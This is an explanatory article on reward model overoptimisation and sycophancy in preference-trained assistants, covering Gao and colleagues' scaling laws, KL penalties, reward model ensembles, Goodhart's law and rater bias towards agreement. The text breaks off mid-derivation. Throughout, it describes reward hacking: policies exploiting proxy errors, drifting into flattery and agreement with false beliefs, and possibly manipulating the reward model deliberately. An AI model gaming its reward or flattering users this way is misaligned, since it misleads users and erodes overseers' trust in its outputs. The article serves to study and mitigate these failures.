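# Reward model overoptimisation and stopping rules against sycophancy in preference-trained assistants

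## What is a reward model, and what does it mean to optimise it too far?

Companies train AI assistants partly on human approval. People compare answers, a reward model learns to predict which ones they will choose, and further training pushes the assistant towards answers the reward model scores highly. This improves the assistant up to a point, after which the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. For example, the answers can become sycophantic, affirming what a user believes or wants to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement.

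Suppose a user writes that the sun looks yellow from space and asks for a comment. One answer explains that the sun looks white from space and that the Earth's atmosphere makes it appear yellow. Another warmly agrees, compliments the user's knowledge of astronomy, and adds a plausible paragraph about the sun's surface temperature. A rater with no firm view on the sun's colour picks the second answer.

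The belief in the example is one of 266 misconceptions that Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) collected for an experiment in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, and it belongs to the hardest group. They showed crowd-workers two answers to each misconception, a persuasive one that agreed with it and one that refuted it. The workers usually chose the refutation, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The rater in the example is therefore not typical, but such choices do occur, and nothing later in the training process marks them as mistakes.

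### From raw text to a reward model

Developers train an assistant in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a vast amount of text. It can then continue a document but is not yet very good at answering questions. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) put questions to three open models at this stage, and the output tended to run on into made-up questions. Next, in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains the model on example prompts with good responses, and it starts to behave like an assistant. From here on, we call the model a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, meaning a probability distribution over responses to any given prompt.

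The next stage is preference training. Raters see a prompt with two responses and mark the better one, many thousands of times. People can't judge every response the policy produces in training, so the developer fits a reward model to the raters' choices. A reward model is usually a language model modified to take in a prompt and a response and return a single number.

Most developers fit it with a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. For two responses A and B to the same prompt, with rewards r(A) and r(B), the formula is

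P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Suppose the reward model gives the warm agreement about the sun a score of 1.5 and the correction 0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that about 73 raters in 100 would choose the agreement. Equal scores would mean an even split, and a difference of 3 would mean about 95 in 100. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores until these predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Conversely, if 60% of raters choose the agreement, the best-fitting difference is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

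Only the differences between scores for the same prompt affect the predictions. Adding 10 to every score for a prompt would change no prediction, so a score of 1.5 means nothing by itself. The formula also has no term for truth. When a correct answer scores well, it is because raters tended to choose answers like it.

The predictions are often wrong. Sharma and colleagues cite an accuracy of about 72% for a reward model with 52 billion parameters on Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a widely used set of preference data. Random guessing would get 50%. Some of the errors are unavoidable, because raters disagree with each other and no single score can match them all.

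### Three ways to push on the score

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the goal in a form equivalent to this:

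maximise (average reward) − (1/s) × (KL distance from the starting policy).

Here s is the optimisation strength. A small s makes movement expensive and keeps the policy close to home; a large s lets it chase reward. (The literature is confusing on this point. Shapira and colleagues use the letter β for s, while Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey, use β for the coefficient on the penalty, which is 1/s.)

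Best-of-n optimises against a reward model without training the policy. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Raising n from 4 to 64 applies more optimisation pressure, because the chosen response comes from further out in the upper tail of the scores. Researchers like the method because it is simple and they can calculate its effects exactly.

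Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on pairs of responses, without a separate reward model. It makes the response raters chose more likely relative to the one they rejected. In effect, the change in a response's log-probability since the start of training replaces the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula. The developer therefore has no separate reward score to plot.

Rewards can also come from sources other than human choices. Wang and colleagues describe training on AI judges' verdicts and on automatic checks such as unit tests for code.

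### How far has the policy moved?

To talk about optimising "too far" one needs a measure of distance. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL distance, between the trained policy π and the starting policy π₀:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average, over responses y that π produces, of ln[π(y) / π₀(y)].

The distance is the average natural logarithm of how many times more likely each response the trained policy now gives has become since the start, and it is measured in nats. If nothing has changed, every ratio is 1 and the distance is zero.

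Suppose the starting policy has only two responses, correcting the user about the sun 80% of the time and agreeing 20% of the time. If training moves the policy to a 50/50 split, the KL distance is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22 nats. If the policy ends up agreeing 90% of the time, the distance is about 1.15 nats. Because KL distance behaves roughly like a squared length, researchers often plot its square root, d. Here d is about 0.47 in the first case and 1.07 in the second.

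*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses a closed formula throughout its experiments for the KL divergence between best-of-n and the starting policy, KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n. Four samples give about 0.64 nats, a thousand about 5.9, and sixty thousand about 10. Because the divergence grows much more slowly than the computation required, best-of-n never moves very far from the starting policy.

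KL distance works as a gauge of optimisation because it starts at zero and, in the reinforcement-learning runs of Gao and colleagues, rose steadily during training. Within one method, reward models of different sizes also produced the same family of curves when plotted against d. KL distance does not work for comparing methods, because reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to make it worse. Gao and colleagues also point out a more basic limitation, which is that a policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, adding distance without changing any score, while a tiny but well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal at almost no distance. A distance of five nats from the starting policy is therefore informative only when compared with other runs of the same kind.

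### Goodhart's law and overoptimisation

Gao and colleagues state Goodhart's law in its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The reward model measures answer quality, and preference training turns that measure into a target.

The score then stops being a good measure because a reward model learns from the kinds of responses that raters saw. Early in training, the policy still writes responses like these, and a higher score mostly means a better answer. Strong optimisation then moves the policy, as Wang and colleagues describe it, into regions of the response space that the reward model's training data barely covered. Scores there are unreliable, and optimisation favours the responses whose scores are too high.

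Researchers call the score being optimised the proxy score, and the score that represents true quality in an experiment the gold score. Overoptimisation means optimising the proxy score past the point where true quality stops rising and begins to fall. Suppose the proxy score rises from 0 to 2 while the gold score rises from 0 to 1. The gap between the scores is not overoptimisation, because the policy still improved. If the proxy score then rises to 3 while the gold score falls to 0.8, the policy is overoptimised, even though it is still better than it was at the start. Gao and colleagues measured gold scores that rise and then fall in this way, using a large reward model in place of human raters.

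Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that train without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies DPO and related methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as a stand-in for true quality. The formula Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also described how those win rates changed with d.

### Whose mistake is it?

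So far, "true quality" has meant two different things: what raters would prefer if asked, and what is actually true or good for the user. A reward can be a poor measure of either.

Reward-model error is the difference between a reward model's scores and what raters would actually prefer. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote ordinary answers to exaggerate one feature at a time. To make an answer vaguer, for instance, they replaced a specific claim about exercise and diabetes risk with a string of remarks about health and well-being. They then compared the scores of four reward models with the majority vote of three human judges. The scores disagreed with the vote more than half the time on vagueness, and also on jargon. Small imbalances in the training data are the likely cause. When only one of two responses used jargon, raters had chosen it 54.4%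 of the time, and a reward model can learn to favour jargon much more consistently than that.

Rater bias is a difference between what raters prefer and what is true or good for the user. The rater who picks the warm answer about the sun is an example. A reward model that learns from this choice has made no error, because it accurately reflects the rater's preference. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater might choose this way because the agreeing answer feels kinder to the user, or because the rater shares the misconception. The second reason matters more when users rate the answers to their own questions, because the person who holds the false belief is then also the rater. Such user ratings were part of the signal behind OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025.

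The strength of this bias depends a good deal on who is asked. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) graded responses in three sets of human preference data for how far they validated the user. Chosen responses were on average only modestly more validating than rejected ones, and often the user deserved the validation. Two of the datasets differed on moral or interpersonal claims that the graders marked as invalid. In Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a public website vote on answers, the more validating response to such claims won 23.4 percentage points more often than it lost. In Community Alignment, which recruits annotators in five countries, it lost 2.3 points more often than it won.

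Suppose a developer distrusts a rising reward score and asks a fresh sample from the same pool of raters to compare the policy's new answers with its old ones. This check can reveal errors in the reward model. If the policy has drifted into vagueness that only the reward model favours, the raters will choose the old answers. But the check can't reveal the raters' own bias, because if the policy has drifted into agreeing with false beliefs that they share or indulge, they will choose the new answers, just as the reward model does. A larger sample would only measure the same preference more precisely. Finding the bias requires a standard from outside the pool, such as checked facts, expert judges, or raters with the time and permission to look things up (the crowd-workers in Sharma and colleagues' experiment were told not to).

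### How researchers measure sycophancy

Counting how often an assistant agrees with users doesn't measure sycophancy, because users are often right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use "sycophancy" only for inappropriate agreement, where the context called for correction, qualification or resistance. Most tests try, in different ways, to create a situation in which agreement would be inappropriate.

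One family of tests measures how a model responds to pushback. In the version of the SycEval benchmark that Yang and colleagues ran, the model answers a mathematical or medical question and then faces four rebuttals of increasing force, from a plain contradiction to one with a citation. The score measures how often the model changes a correct answer to a wrong one. Much less pressure can be enough to change an answer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that a bare "are you sure?" flipped 46% of answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks.

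In tests of stated opinions, the user gives a short autobiography that includes some political or philosophical views, then asks which of two positions the model supports rather than asking a factual question. The score is the share of replies that match the user's side. With only two options, some replies match by chance, so a score of 50% here means something very different from a score of 50% in a test where the user pushes back on the model's answer.

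The third kind of test measures excessive validation in personal advice, where there is often no fact to get wrong. The ELEPHANT benchmark includes posts from a Reddit forum in which people asked whether they had behaved badly and the community decided that they had. A judge model checks whether the assistant's reply validates the poster anyway, avoids giving direct guidance, or accepts the poster's framing of events.

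These three measures can move in different directions, so they are not readings of one underlying quantity. Yang and colleagues followed Tülu 3, a model with openly published training stages, from the end of SFT to its final version. Its pushback score fell from 50.9% to 45.7%, its opinion score rose from 84.8% to 93.5%, and its advice score hardly moved (74.5% to 74.0%). A developer who watched only the pushback score would have concluded that later training was making the model less sycophantic, even though it was siding with users' opinions more often. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports that even on factual questions, the sycophancy rate has a correlation of only 0.51 across models with the regression rate, which tracks the loss of initially correct answers. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) worked on models' internal activations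 and could turn sycophantic agreement up or down without affecting sycophantic praise, and the reverse.

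## How does true quality rise and then fall as optimisation continues?

Finding where an assistant's quality peaks requires measuring it at many stages of optimisation. This is expensive with human raters, because neighbouring stages differ only slightly and telling them apart takes a great many judgements. Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model in place of human raters. It could score as many responses as they wanted, so they could plot the whole curve.

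### The experiment

The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that trained GPT-3 models to follow instructions. Gao and colleagues took pairs of responses to the same prompt and marked as preferred whichever one the gold model scored higher. They set aside a tenth of the resulting 100,000 synthetic comparisons for validation and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest.

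They then optimised a policy against each proxy, separately using best-of-n and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty, because the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold scores. Its effect on the gold score was much like that of stopping early. During optimisation, they recorded the proxy and gold scores, shifting both so that the starting policy averaged zero and scaling the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

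One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge" from 10 samples, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From 100 samples, it picked an answer about a tornado being a swirling cloud of air, which had a higher proxy score (0.90) but a lower gold score (−0.34). Results for single prompts vary a good deal, but the gold score averaged over many prompts rises and then falls smoothly.

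### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues fitted a separate formula for each method. With d as the square root of the KL distance and R as the gold score, the formulas are

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d).

The constants α and β differ by method and proxy. Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how quickly the improvement wears off.

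True quality peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). (A figure caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1) and its height is β times that distance.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
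|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | β × exp(α/β − 1) |
| Share of the peak score at half that distance | 75% | 85% |
| Share of the peak score at twice that distance | 0% | 61% |

With made-up coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which is a KL distance of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples per prompt. By the formula, the gain falls back to zero at d = 5, but reaching that point would take about 200 billion samples per prompt, so in practice best-of-n never loses its whole gain.

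For reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.3, the gold score peaks at about 3.1 near d = 10.3, or about 106 nats. The gain disappears at d = 28, and nothing prevents a long training run from going that far.

The reinforcement learning peak is very sensitive to β because of the exponential. If β were 0.25 instead of 0.3, the peak would move from d = 10.3 to d = 20.1, so a developer who fits the curve to the early part of a run and extrapolates may misjudge the peak badly. But the curve is fairly flat near the top, and stopping at half the distance to the peak still keeps 85% of the maximum gain, whatever the coefficients are.

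Gao and colleagues chose these formulas by trying different forms on their data rather than deriving them from a theory. They settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results when they extended the experiment to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable. Its slope at d = 0 is infinite, so it can't be right at the very start of training, but alternatives without this flaw either extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant. The proxy scores were harder to model, and no formula the team tried fitted them well.

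The two methods look much more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score instead of d. Reinforcement learning needs a larger rise in proxy score for the same early improvement in gold score, but it peaks at a higher gold score.

### What moves the peak?

Larger reward models are harder to overoptimise. In the reinforcement learning runs, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for proxies of every size, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. A smaller β in the formula means a later and higher peak. The trend was regular enough for them to predict peak gold scores from proxy size.

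More data also helps, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data barely helped. After one pass over 2,000 comparisons, the validation loss was 0.686, where guessing gives 0.693. Four passes over the same comparisons lowered it only to 0.684, while a single pass over 8,000 different ones lowered it to 0.655. Above the threshold, more data gave better gold scores and less overoptimisation, but α and β showed no clear trend.

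Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found a cleaner pattern with newer models. Their gold reward model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with each proxy at any n up to 8,192. This score rose linearly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons, which is very slow growth. If the score were exactly proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. For the smallest proxies, a formula based on ln M fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that growth is slow.

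Aouad and colleagues also argue that comparisons give information only about the responses that appear in them or resemble them, so picking a good response is a bit like picking the best of a limited number of draws from a bell curve. The best of m draws lies about √(2 ln m) standard deviations above the average, which grows slowly however well one chooses. In their theory, the KL distance a developer allows should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. The theory accounts for a ceiling on the gain, but explaining the fall beyond the peak also requires a proxy that goes wrong on unfamiliar responses. The experiments covered best-of-n and a mathematical reweighting of sampled responses that approximates reinforcement learning, without training a policy or using human raters.

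Policy size made little difference to overoptimisation in the one comparison Gao and colleagues made, between 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and had less to gain, but both peaked at almost the same KL distance, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This surprised the team, who thought a more capable policy might exploit the proxy's mistakes sooner. Two sizes are too few to rule out a trend as policies get larger.

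### Do several reward models do better than one?

If a proxy fails because of errors specific to that model, a developer can train several proxies and distrust any response whose scores differ widely between them. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores. Mean optimisation uses the average, worst-case optimisation uses the lowest score, and uncertainty-weighted optimisation uses the average minus a multiple of the variance across the five scores.

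Suppose a bad response gets 2 from four proxies and 7 from a fifth, which overrates it. A better response gets 2.5 from all five. Mean optimisation picks the bad response because its average is higher (3 against 2.5). Worst-case optimisation scores the bad response at 2, and uncertainty-weighted optimisation, which here subtracts 0.5 times the variance from the mean, scores it at 1. The better response stays at 2.5 under both methods, so both pick it.

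Coste and colleagues followed the experimental design of Gao and colleagues, with open models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They also ran a version with 25% of the labels flipped, to imitate disagreement between human raters. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, they saw no overoptimisation under the worst-case or uncertainty-weighted method, but mean optimisation did overoptimise when the labels were noisy. In PPO, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted methods reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it entirely. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

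Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using preferences from human annotators. They pretrained five language models from scratch, differing only in random seed, and fine-tuned each of them five times into a reward model. The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary validation data. On the responses that optimisation selected, they disagreed, and they disagreed most when they came from different pretraining runs. Ensembles built across pretraining runs accordingly worked best. On a summarisation task with best-of-n, the chosen summaries beat those of the starting policy 90% of the time, against 87.3% for ensembles that shared a pretraining run and 85.3% for single reward models. (Another model did the judging.)

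But all the reward models in the ensemble shared some mistakes. In the preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both chosen and rejected responses were lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half were. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward was for factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and dropped their numbers, since a vague summary contains little that can be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimisation pushes responses so far from the training data that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Their scores then agree, so the ensemble registers no uncertainty.

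Pretraining five models is also costly. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists cheaper designs, such as putting several scoring heads on one shared model or averaging the parameters of several reward models. Designs that share a pretrained model lose the variety that comes from separate pretraining, which helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

For sycophancy, the shared mistakes matter most. If raters tend to choose answers that agree with the user, every reward model trained on their choices will learn the same tendency. All five models will then give such an answer similar scores, so an ensemble won't penalise it.

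### Why does the gold score turn down?

Optimising an imperfect measure could produce smaller and smaller gains in true quality without ever causing a fall. To explain the shape of their curves, Gao and colleagues use a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, which divides the effects of Goodhart's law into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial types.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, both following bell curves centred on zero. Among responses with a given proxy score, the average gold score is

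proxy score × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

If the gold score has variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.5, the expected gold score is 2/3 of the proxy score. A proxy score of 3 then corresponds to an expected gold score of 2, and a proxy score of 6 to one of 4. The expected gold score is lower than the proxy score because part of a high proxy score is noise, but it keeps rising with it. Gao and colleagues connect this effect with α. The proxy score grows roughly in proportion to d, and they interpret the difference between its slope and α as the amount lost to noise.

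Extremal Goodhart happens when a pattern that held in the training data breaks down outside it. For example, longer answers might be better across the lengths that raters saw, so the reward model learns to favour length. Optimisation then produces answers much longer than any the raters saw, and the extra length makes them worse. Gao and colleagues expect this effect to be the main cause of the fall, and therefore of β. On this reading, β shrinks in larger reward models because they handle unfamiliar responses better. Wang and colleagues describe a related cause, compression, in which a reward model reduces a complicated human objective to a simpler representation and a capable policy exploits what was lost.

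In causal Goodhart, a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. For example, informative answers may tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative. Gao and colleagues expect causal Goodhart to look much like noise in their data. In adversarial Goodhart, a policy deliberately manipulates its reward model. They thought their models were too weak to do this, and they warn that the curves may not hold for models that can.

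The link between the constants and the causes is a plausible interpretation. No experiment in the paper varied the noise alone, or varied unfamiliarity while holding the noise fixed.

### When a KL penalty may fail

The noise argument depends on the reward model's errors not being heavy-tailed. Errors are heavy-tailed when extreme ones are much more common than under a bell curve. (Formally, the probability of an error above x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t.) *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that, with such errors, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at a KL distance arbitrarily close to zero, while being no more useful than the starting policy.

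A policy can raise its average reward substantially with little KL distance from the starting policy by very rarely giving an absurdly overrated response. Suppose the starting policy's rewards have a heavy tail, with probability 1/x² of exceeding x. One response in a trillion then has a reward above a million. If the new policy gives such responses once in 100,000 times, the average reward rises by at least 10, but the KL distance is less than 0.0002 nats because the other 99,999 responses in 100,000 are just as before. With a light tail, where the probability is e^(−x), the same change would produce a KL distance of about 10 nats. The KL penalty then works as intended, because extreme rewards are so rare under the starting policy that reaching them requires a large KL distance.

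This proof shows that such policies exist, but ordinary training might never find one. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL distance would grow together. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly didn't find them. The rewards of 16,000 ordinary responses roughly followed a bell curve, although one test on random strings of tokens was ambiguous. They then searched directly for strings with very high rewards. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would increase KL distance by about 13 nats and reward by less than 0.03, a very small gain for such a large change.

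Kwa and colleagues also proved that loosening the KL penalty keeps improving the policy without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit. Gao and colleagues observed a fall in quality instead, so at least one of these conditions must have failed in their experiment. The most likely one is independence. A reward model that overrates long answers makes its largest errors on a particular kind of answer, and Kwa and colleagues agree that real errors are probably not independent. A KL penalty therefore doesn't guarantee improvement in general, even when the errors are light-tailed.

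### Does the pattern hold with human raters and other methods?

Researchers had observed the rise and fall before anyone fitted a curve to it. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained policies to summarise Reddit posts, optimising several against the same reward model with KL penalties of different strengths. Human labellers then compared the results with reference summaries. Under light optimisation, the labellers liked the summaries better. Under stronger optimisation, they liked them less even though the reward model predicted further improvement, and eventually its scores were anti-correlated with the labellers' preferences.

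This experiment provides the most direct evidence in the early literature because people supplied the true score. But it used only one task and an early version of the reward model, and it had too few data points to tell which formula best fits the curve. The team did not optimise its final policies past the point where true quality falls. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the references 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had only supervised training.

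The same paper shows that its reward models were biased towards longer summaries compared with people. Labellers made small edits to improve summaries, and some of these edits made the summary shorter. Other people preferred the shorter versions 76.4% of the time, but the largest reward model tested did so only 62.6% of the time. A policy can exploit such a bias by writing more.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on the same kind of summaries. With all three, win rates rose and then fell. In the runs with the loosest limits on KL distance, the best policy appeared after only a quarter of the first pass through the data, and more training made it worse. The decline was hard to detect from the usual training statistics, because the training loss and the accuracy with which the policy ranked preferred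 responses were only weakly related to its win rate.

Model size mattered here, whereas policy size did not in Gao and colleagues' experiment. A model with 1 billion parameters began to overoptimise almost at once, while one with 6.9 billion resisted overoptimisation much better and showed little or no decline under IPO. The two results probably don't conflict, because in DPO a single network serves as both policy and reward model. Enlarging the policy therefore enlarges the reward model too, and larger reward models are more resistant to overoptimisation.

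These experiments also weaken the case for the exact reinforcement learning formula. Its error on the win rates was half that of a quadratic curve in KL distance, but a quadratic curve in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fit about as well as the reinforcement learning formula did. The evidence that quality rises and then falls is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the logarithmic term in the reinforcement learning formula.

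Newer work has extended the original setting but has not settled the formula. Coste and colleagues report qualitatively reproducing the original results with open models. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) plots gold score against KL distance for several sizes of policy and reward model, but explicitly does not treat the plots as a fitted law.

### What the gold model leaves out

Gao and colleagues count a response as good if the gold model scores it highly. Among the printed answers to the riddle about holes and water, one about potholes had the highest gold score, 0.55, ahead of "A sponge" at 0.48. This could not count as a mistake in the experiment, because the gold model's scores were the standard.

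The curves measure reward-model error but not rater bias, which Gao and colleagues call the main limitation of their work. They note that optimisation can also exploit the gap between the labels people give and what they want, as when a robotic hand learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

As a made-up example, suppose raters' approval follows the best-of-n curve from earlier, with α = 1 and β = 0.2, but 0.3 of that α comes from flattery, which raters enjoy but which doesn't help the user. The benefit to the user is then d(0.7 − 0.2d), which peaks at 0.61 when d = 1.75, or about 57 samples. Raters' approval doesn't peak until about 1,400 samples, and by then the benefit to the user has dropped to 0.50. Even a developer who knew the raters' preferences perfectly and stopped at the peak of their approval would have optimised past the point where the user benefits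 most.

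## Why does training on approval favour agreement with the user?

The flattery in the last example was an assumption. To find out whether real raters reward agreement, Sharma and colleagues analysed the helpfulness part of the HH-RLHF dataset, which Anthropic had used in training Claude 2's reward model.

### What do raters reward?

They took 15,000 pairs of responses and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, which was more empathetic, and which agreed better with the user's stated or implied beliefs. They then fitted a model that predicts the rater's choice from these comparisons:

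P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₂₃f₂₃).

Each f is 1 if response A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they have the same amount. The weights w are fitted. The model predicted 71.3% of choices on held-out pairs, so 23 simple comparisons predict these raters' choices about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which response people preferred, though an authoritative tone was a stronger predictor in some variants of the analysis. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred. All the effects were small. With everything else equal, no single feature moved a response's chance of being preferred more than about 6 percentage points from 50%.

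The regression doesn't separate users who were right from users who were wrong, and raters have good reason to like answers that agree with a user who is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded the users' claims as well as the responses. In HH-RLHF, the preferred response was more validating than its rival in 35.5% of comparisons and less validating in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 points. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. When users made correct factual claims, the margin was over 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. When they made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin was large in Chatbot Arena but only 3.4 points in HH-RLHF.

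Part of the agreement effect in HH-RLHF probably reflects raters rewarding assistants for being right. But a reward model may not learn to distinguish being right from agreeing. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that when the data is full of valid claims, raters could reward validation for good reasons and the model could still learn to associate agreement in general with reward. That would be a reward-model error, on top of any bias in the raters.

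The margins also varied with the situation. Validating responses did better when the user showed little openness to disagreement. Between low-stakes and high-stakes claims, their margin rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. A single general preference for flattery would not easily explain such different patterns.

Results for personal advice are similarly mixed. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compares preferred and rejected responses to 1,404 requests for advice from three preference datasets. The preferred responses contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

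Raters may also give accuracy too little weight. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), factual errors lowered a response's overall score, but much less than other faults did. Raters also marked down responses for factual errors when a model had written them for a different prompt, although the mismatch didn't make their statements less true. Raters' overall impression of a response apparently affected their judgement of its facts. The same effect could lead them to judge an answer that agrees with them as more accurate than it is.

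### How often does a persuasive falsehood win?

In the experiment with 266 misconceptions, Sharma and colleagues compared sycophantic answers with truthful ones. To get strong sycophantic answers, they told a model to argue for the misconception as persuasively as possible, drew 4,096 samples, and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. One kind of truthful answer was a curt, human-written denial such as "I don't think that's right." The other was a full paragraph explaining the mistake.

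The Claude 2 reward model scored the sycophantic answer above the curt denial 95% of the time. This is weak evidence that it favours agreement, because the sycophantic answer was a polished paragraph and the denial was a single sentence. The sycophantic answer usually scored below the full explanation, but it scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest group of misconceptions, which were those Claude 2 rated most likely to be true.

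The crowd-workers' general preference for the refutation, described earlier, is based on 1,330 judgements, five for each misconception. The comparison somewhat favoured the sycophantic answers, since only they had been selected from thousands of samples. This selection makes sense for Sharma and colleagues' purpose, which was to imitate what a highly capable but sycophantic model might write. They also warn that the dataset is only a proof of concept and that a few of the "misconceptions" may be true.

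Bharadwaj and colleagues took 100 questions that expressed an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, and rewrote neutral answers to be more sycophantic. A majority of human judges preferred the sycophantic version only about half the time, and reward models preferred it at a similar rate. Language models acting as judges chose it about 75–85% of the time, so replacing human raters with AI judges could make sycophancy worse.

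Together, these studies show a modest average preference for agreement, with larger effects for some users and some claims. Even a modest preference could explain an assistant that habitually agrees, because optimisation acts on differences in reward, and a small difference can have a large effect on the assistant's behaviour.

### How optimisation amplifies a small preference

Shapira and colleagues start from the RLHF goal given earlier, average reward minus 1/s times the KL distance. For any one prompt, a single policy achieves the best possible trade-off:

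new probability of y = old probability of y × exp(s × r(y)) / Z.

Here r(y) is the reward of response y, and Z is the average of exp(s × r) over the starting policy's responses. Dividing by Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Optimisation therefore keeps the responses the policy could already give and changes how often it gives them. If one response scores a point higher than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of about 2.7 at s = 1 and about 20 at s = 3.

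Now take a prompt where the user is wrong, and let A be 1 for a response that agrees and 0 for one that corrects. The change in the share of agreeing responses is

change in agreement = Cov(A, exp(s × r)) / Z,

where the covariance is over the starting policy's responses. It is positive when agreeing responses tend to have larger weights than correcting ones. If the policy agrees with probability p at the start, the same quantity is

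p(1 − p) × (average weight of agreeing responses − average weight of correcting responses) / Z.

The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the policy almost always corrects the user. Optimisation therefore has little agreement to amplify in a model that is confident of the facts whatever the user believes.

When s is small, exp(s × r) is approximately 1 + s × r, and the formula reduces to

change in agreement ≈ s × p(1 − p) × reward tilt.

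The reward tilt is the average reward of responses that agree with the user minus that of responses that correct the user, on prompts where the user is wrong. Under weak optimisation, agreement rises if the tilt is positive and falls if it is negative.

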